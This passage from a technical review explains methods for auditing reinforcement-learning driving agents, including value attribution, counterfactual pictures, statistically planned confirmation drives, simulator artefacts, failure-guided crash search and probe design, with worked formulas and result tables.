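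They took a layer of the network that detects objects and calculated how much each of its signals contributed to the estimate. The contributions c add up to the difference between the estimate and V₀, the estimate when all the signals in that layer are zero:

$$\sum_i c_i=V(s)-V_0$$

Coins usually had positive contributions, and enemies and buzzsaws had negative ones. The method also explained some errors. In one scene, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin.

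A feature's contribution to the estimate can have the wrong sign, however. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but in the second case the wall lowers the estimate even though it appears at the end of the level. Removing only the wall from the scene would show how it affects the estimate, although the edited scene might never occur in the game.

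To test their interpretation of the network, the researchers edited its weights so that later layers could no longer use the signal for one type of object. They then had each version play 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Original network | Buzzsaw signal removed | Signal for enemies moving left removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
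| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly caused collisions with the object it targeted. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the extra collisions with enemies moving right. The layer feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the collisions confirm what the signals detect, but they don't show that the method divided the estimate correctly.

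The edit also did not fully blind the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, compared with 12.76% for the edited network. The edited network could evidently still detect buzzsaws in ways the researchers had not found.

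## Confirming a suspected failure by driving the agent

A strange value estimate, or a set of pictures with no pedestrians in it, gives an auditor reason to suspect a failure, but the auditor has to let the agent drive to find out whether it fails. How much driving is worth doing to check a suspicion depends partly on how well people find faults by looking at pictures.

### How well people find faults from pictures

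User studies suggest that generated pictures help people identify flawed agents, although the tasks were easier than an audit. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed non-experts frames from the game Space Invaders next to slightly altered copies in which the agent would choose a different action, for instance because an enemy had disappeared. Participants were better at identifying an agent that could not see one type of object when they had the altered pictures than when they had similar frames from the real game or no explanation.

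This kind of flaw is easy to spot. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that it is enough to notice that the unseen object never changes in the pictures while other objects often do. An auditor who notices that no pedestrian appears among the low-value scenes is reasoning in much the same way. Both inferences have the same weakness, because a generator that cannot redraw an object will also leave it unchanged.

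Huber and colleagues therefore set a harder task, with three Pac-Man agents that had different rewards. One earned the most for eating ghosts that had turned blue, another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived. All three could see everything in the game, so participants had to work out each agent's strategy from how the objects changed in the team's pictures. These pictures helped participants more than the other explanations the team tested. In a later user study, *RACCER* (2023), people who saw pictures made with the same method reached 70.94% accuracy in a test of how well they understood an agent's behaviour, while those who saw RACCER's own explanations did better.

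Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, ran a randomized study with 70 participants. They trained agents to make coffee from invented recipes in a modified version of Crafter, always in the same kitchen, and then tampered with one thing so that the agent failed. All participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of a scene in which the agent would have acted correctly, generated by a reverse world model, which predicts the scene before an action rather than after it. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

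| What the team changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needs | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an object the recipe needs | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked the way to an object the recipe needs | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object the recipe does not need | 27% | 3% |
| **All four scenarios** | **65%** | **27%** |

The pictures more than doubled the success rate and took participants no extra time. But when the agent depended on an object that should not have mattered, nearly three quarters of the participants who saw the pictures still chose the wrong answer. This scenario is the closest to a driving agent that stops at red lights because of some other cue. Unlike an auditor, the participants also knew that something was wrong and had a short list of causes to choose from.

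Participants given pictures also reported more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it fail four times. An auditor's increased confidence after looking at pictures is therefore not evidence that the agent is safe.

None of these four studies involved driving. The separate studies of critical states and reward bars used highway driving agents, but they showed people recorded scenes and bar charts instead of generated pictures.

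### From a suspicion to a prediction

A suspicion such as "the agent may not recognize pedestrians" is too vague to test. The auditor can turn it into a prediction and test it as follows:

1. Write down the prediction, with numbers, before driving. For example, the agent will hit a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second in at least 5% of drives. If the same pedestrian stays on the pavement, it will have a collision in at most 1%.
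2. Build new scenes in pairs, with and without the hazard, and vary the road, the traffic and the pedestrian's timing. Leave out the scene that raised the suspicion, because the search picked it for its extreme value.
3. Check that a competent driver could avoid the collision in every scene.
4. Fix the number of drives in advance and run all of them, even if the first few look decisive.
5. Report both collision rates with their uncertainty. Then watch the failed drives and sort them by cause, as the Tartu team did with its stop-sign violations.

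The scenes without the hazard show how often the agent crashes for other reasons. If it crashes in 5% of drives both with and without the pedestrian, the agent has a problem, but the pedestrian isn't the cause. Rupprecht and colleagues reported neither rate for their 2019 distracted-pedestrian test.

### How many drives a test needs

Suppose that the true collision rate is p₁ without the hazard and p₂ with it. The number of drives needed for each version is roughly

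$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 5%, n is about 280, so the test requires 560 drives. At 20 seconds each, the drives take just over three hours in a simulator that runs in real time.

The number of drives needed depends heavily on the size of the fault. About ten drives of each version are enough if the agent hits the pedestrian half the time, but telling a 2% collision rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 of each.

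For the report, the auditor can use the Wilson interval, which still works reasonably well when crashes are rare. If a share p̂ of n drives ended in a crash, the 95% interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

| Drives of each version | Interval if 1% crashed | Interval if 5% crashed |
|---|---|---|
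| 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

With 100 drives the two intervals overlap widely, and with 300 they just separate.

These figures assume that every drive is independent. Drives from the same starting scene tend to end the same way, so repeating them adds less information. If m drives start from each scene and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n drives are worth only

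$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If outcomes within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, ten drives from each of 30 scenes give about as much information as 55 independent drives. It is better to build 300 different scenes and drive each one once.

### Collisions caused by the simulator

Running more drives doesn't help confirm a suspected failure if the simulator itself causes the collisions. In AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives, the other cars replay recorded movements and can run into a slower agent from behind. One of the simulators that SAFER uses has the same flaw.

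Yin and colleagues counted how often this happened to the version of ARGUS that drives from simple rendered views. They tested it on 441 scenes right after self-play, and again after further training that included replayed traffic. The further training took less than 1% as many steps as self-play.

| | After self-play | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which another car hit the agent from behind | 147 | 13 |
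| Scenes failed because of a collision that was the agent's fault | 24 | 17 |
| Scenes failed because the agent left the road | 7 | 1 |
| Scenes failed because the agent strayed too far from the recorded path | 23 | 22 |
| Average progress along the route | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| AlpaSim score | 61.1 | 89.3 |

AlpaSim doesn't count being hit from behind as a failure, but the collision reduces the drive's progress and lowers its score. About two thirds of the agent's gain in score came from making more progress in those 147 scenes. The failures that AlpaSim does count fell much less, from 54 to 40. The agent had mainly adapted to traffic that never brakes, and its average speed rose by more than a third. In HUGSIM, another simulator, its score fell by 4.5 points.

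This artefact can reverse the result of a confirmation test. Suppose the agent reliably brakes for the pedestrian while a replayed car follows close behind. The car runs into the agent in the scenes with the pedestrian, but not in the scenes without one. An auditor who counted every contact would confirm a fault in an agent that was right to brake, but would pass an agent that drove on and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

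The auditor should record which vehicle hit which. Yin and colleagues' training simulator counts a contact as a rear-end collision if the other car touches the agent's rear bumper but not its front one. Another easy check is to rerun the test without the following car. Replacing the replayed cars with copies of the agent can hide a real failure, because the copies may always give way.

The rule about straying from the recorded path can also produce false failures. AlpaSim counts a drive as failed if the car goes more than 4 metres to either side of that path, because its reconstructed images become unreliable there. This rule accounted for 19 of the 65 failures of the camera-based ARGUS, and in at least one of those the car didn't hit anything or leave the road.

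### Letting a failure estimate choose the drives

A good agent rarely crashes, so an auditor who has no particular suspicion and drives it through random scenes may wait a long time for a crash. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive its car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough.

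Their alternative was to train a network to predict failures and use its predictions to choose the drives. They tested it in the driving game TORCS, with agents trained to make progress without crashing. The search drew a batch of random track shapes, had the agent drive the one with the highest predicted chance of a crash, and repeated this until the agent hit a wall. For the median of five agents, it needed 5 drives on average to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. The search took about a minute, plus five minutes to train the network, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

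#### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The finished agent crashed too rarely to provide training data for the predictor. Uesato and colleagues used drives recorded while the agent was still learning, when it crashed more often. The predictor f receives the track x and a description θ of the version that drove it, including how far training had progressed. It learns to estimate the probability of a crash:

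$$f(x,\theta)\approx P(\text{crash}\mid x,\theta)$$

In the simplest case, this probability is the product of a track's difficulty g(x) and a version's weakness h(θ). If an early version crashes 100 times as often as the finished one, it gives the network 100 times as many crashes from which to learn g. The network may estimate h badly for the finished agent, but this doesn't affect the search, because the error changes every track's prediction by the same factor and so leaves their ranking the same.

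The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A trick the agent discovers late in training, such as driving around the end of a red stop line, might not appear in the older data. The experiment was also much simpler than driving in traffic, since the search varied only the shape of the track and counted only collisions with walls.

#### Getting a failure rate back from a biased search

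The crash rate in a search like this is not the agent's normal crash rate, because the search prefers difficult tracks. Uesato and colleagues correct for this when they estimate how often an agent fails. They accept each random track with probability √f(x), and give each resulting crash a weight that is inversely proportional to that probability:

$$\hat P=\frac{Z}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{f(x_i)}},\qquad Z=\text{average of }\sqrt{f(x)}\text{ over ordinary tracks}$$

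Cᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of tracks are difficult, with a crash probability of 16%, the rest have a crash probability of 1%, and f is correct. The true overall crash rate is 2.5%. The search accepts difficult tracks four times as often as the others, so they make up 31% of its drives, and 5.6% of the drives end in a crash. The weights bring the estimate back to 2.5%.

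This method needed 750 drives in TORCS to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous kind of track as safe, the estimate will often be too low when the number of drives is limited. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside as a safeguard, which at most doubles the number of drives.

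### Finding crashes that the agent could have avoided

ScenePilot, the scene generator from Ruan and colleagues, uses its collision-risk predictor during the drive to guide a vehicle that tries to make the agent crash. The team trains the predictor at the same time as that vehicle, but there is no policy that it helps to train directly. At each step, the predictor's estimate Φ̂ moves towards the target

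$$y_t=c_t+\gamma\,\hat\Phi(s_{t+1})+\gamma F(s_{t+1})-F(s_t),\qquad F(s)=\frac{\kappa}{d(s)}$$

Here c_t is 1 if a collision happens at step t and 0 otherwise, d is the distance to the nearest attacking vehicle, and κ is a constant. The program limits the target to between 0 and 1. Collisions count more heavily in training because they are rare.

The terms with F give the network something to learn from before any collision happens. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, closing the gap from 10 metres to 8 raises the target by about 0.02. To get the final risk, the program adds F(s) back to the network's estimate. That estimate can't be negative, so the final risk never falls below κ/d, or below 1 if κ/d is greater than 1. A close but harmless vehicle therefore always gets some risk, which an auditor should not mistake for something the network has learned.

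#### Testing whether a crash was avoidable

A crash that nobody could have prevented reveals little about the agent. Ruan and colleagues therefore calculate a second number, σ, from the physics of braking and steering. For two vehicles heading towards each other, the distance they need to stop is

$$d_{\text{limit}}=\frac{v_1^2}{2a_1}+\frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

where v is a vehicle's speed and a is its strongest possible braking. At 10 metres per second each, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, they need 16.7 metres. The program makes a similar calculation for sideways movement and combines the two:

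$$\sigma=1-\left\lVert\frac{\max\big(0,\;d_{\text{limit}}-\text{gap}-l\big)}{d_{\text{limit}}}\right\rVert$$

The fraction is the share of the required distance that is missing in each direction, and l is the extra distance that swerving could provide in the time left. If σ is zero or more, the program treats the crash as avoidable.

Suppose the vehicles above are only 5 metres apart, so 70% of the stopping distance is missing. If 50% of the required sideways distance is also missing, the Euclidean norm of the two shortfalls is 0.86, and σ is 0.14. If 80% of the sideways distance is missing, σ is −0.06, and the crash counts as unavoidable. The calculation assumes that both vehicles react instantly, so some crashes that count as avoidable may be unavoidable for a real car.

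During training, the attacking vehicle normally learns to raise the risk, but it switches to raising σ whenever σ is too low or about to become so. This combination gave ScenePilot its lead of 6.2 percentage points in collision rate over the best competing method. In two of the eight kinds of traffic situation, the team also tested each signal alone:

| Signal used | Collisions, other vehicle running a red light | Collisions, right turn |
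|---|---|---|
| Risk predictor only | 37% | 12% |
| Physics score only | 75% | 74% |
| Both | 93% | 91% |

The risk predictor alone contributed much less than the physics score, so the high collision rate is only partial evidence that the predictor had learned where the agent is weak.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the crashes were avoidable. Ruan and colleagues retrained one agent on ScenePilot's scenes and tested it on routes it had not trained on. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, so most of the original crashes must have been avoidable for a car with the same controls and sensors.

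### Placing trial drives where the logs are thin

An auditor often has recorded drives from human drivers or an earlier system but can run only a few new ones. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) describe in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* how to choose those new drives, which they call probes, when the goal is to estimate the agent's average return. The probes should cover situations and actions that are common for the agent but scarce in the recorded drives.

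Their criterion compares d(s, a), the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in situation s, with q(s, a), the share of the combined logs and probes that covers it:

$$\Psi=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)}$$

Ψ is 1 when the data match the agent's behavior exactly, and it grows without limit if the data leave out something the agent does. Suppose the agent spends 20% of its time at busy junctions, but they make up only 2% of the data from 1,000 recorded drives. Ψ is then 2.65. Adding 100 drives by the agent lowers it to 1.76, while adding 100 probes that spend 60% of their time at busy junctions lowers it to 1.24.

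The probes begin where ordinary drives begin and have to reach a junction by driving, so the method considers only combinations of situations that some driver could produce. It then works out how that driver should act, collects some of the probes, updates its estimates and plans the rest. The experiments used three rounds of this.

A specially designed policy drives the probes in place of the agent under audit, so any crash during a probe is that policy's and not the agent's. The auditor reweights the policy's rewards to estimate what the agent would have earned.

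#### Results on Waymo data

Li and colleagues tested the method on an agent trained with SAC in V-Max, using scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The logs came from the human drivers, and the reward penalized leaving the road and touching another object. The table gives the typical error in the estimated return, in hundredths of a reward point, over 50 repetitions.

| Recorded drives | New drives | Logs only | Human driving with random actions | The agent itself | Designed probes |
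|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | **2.48** |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.87 | **1.88** |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | **1.13** |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.83 | 2.85 | 1.88 | **1.43** |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | **1.39** |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | **1.13** |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | **1.55** | 1.72 |

With 50 new drives, the designed probes gave about half the error of letting the agent drive. With 200, the difference was smaller than the statistical uncertainty. In the setting with only 500 recorded drives, letting the agent drive gave the lower error, though that difference was also smaller than the uncertainty.

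The discount factor in this experiment is a serious limitation for a safety audit. It was 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a collision two seconds into a drive has only 12% of its full weight, and one after five seconds has 0.5%. Even a very accurate estimate of this return could therefore contain almost no information about later collisions. The auditor can choose a larger discount factor, but the criterion would still allocate few probes to hazards that the agent rarely meets. Li and colleagues suggest studying the worst outcomes, rather than the average, in future work.

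### What pictures add to a crash search

The methods produce different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What the auditor gets | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value-guided pictures | Ideas about what the critic has or has not learned | Anything that the generator cannot draw |
| Paired confirmation drives | Collision rates with and without one hazard | Hazards that nobody thought of testing |
| Failure predictor from Uesato and colleagues | Crashes and, after reweighting, an overall crash rate | Faults that appear only late in training |
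| ScenePilot from Ruan and colleagues | Crashes that were probably avoidable | Hazards other than the attacking vehicle |
| Probe design from Li and colleagues | The agent's average return | Faults in rare situations |

If the auditor only wants to find crashes, searching for them directly is better. It requires neither the agent's critic nor an image generator, and every result is a crash the auditor can replay. None of these studies compares such a search with value-guided pictures on the same agent, so nobody knows whether the pictures would reveal faults that the search misses.

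Pictures are more useful for working out what a group of crashes has in common. A crash search may return 50 collisions at junctions without showing whether the agent overlooked the other car or expected it to stop. The auditor can edit the other car's position and speed in those scenes and see which changes affect the critic's value estimates. If changing the car's speed doesn't affect the estimates, for example, the auditor can predict that the agent will crash more often when the other car is fast, and test that with paired drives. Those drives need new junctions, because the 50 crashes that suggested the prediction can't also be evidence for it.
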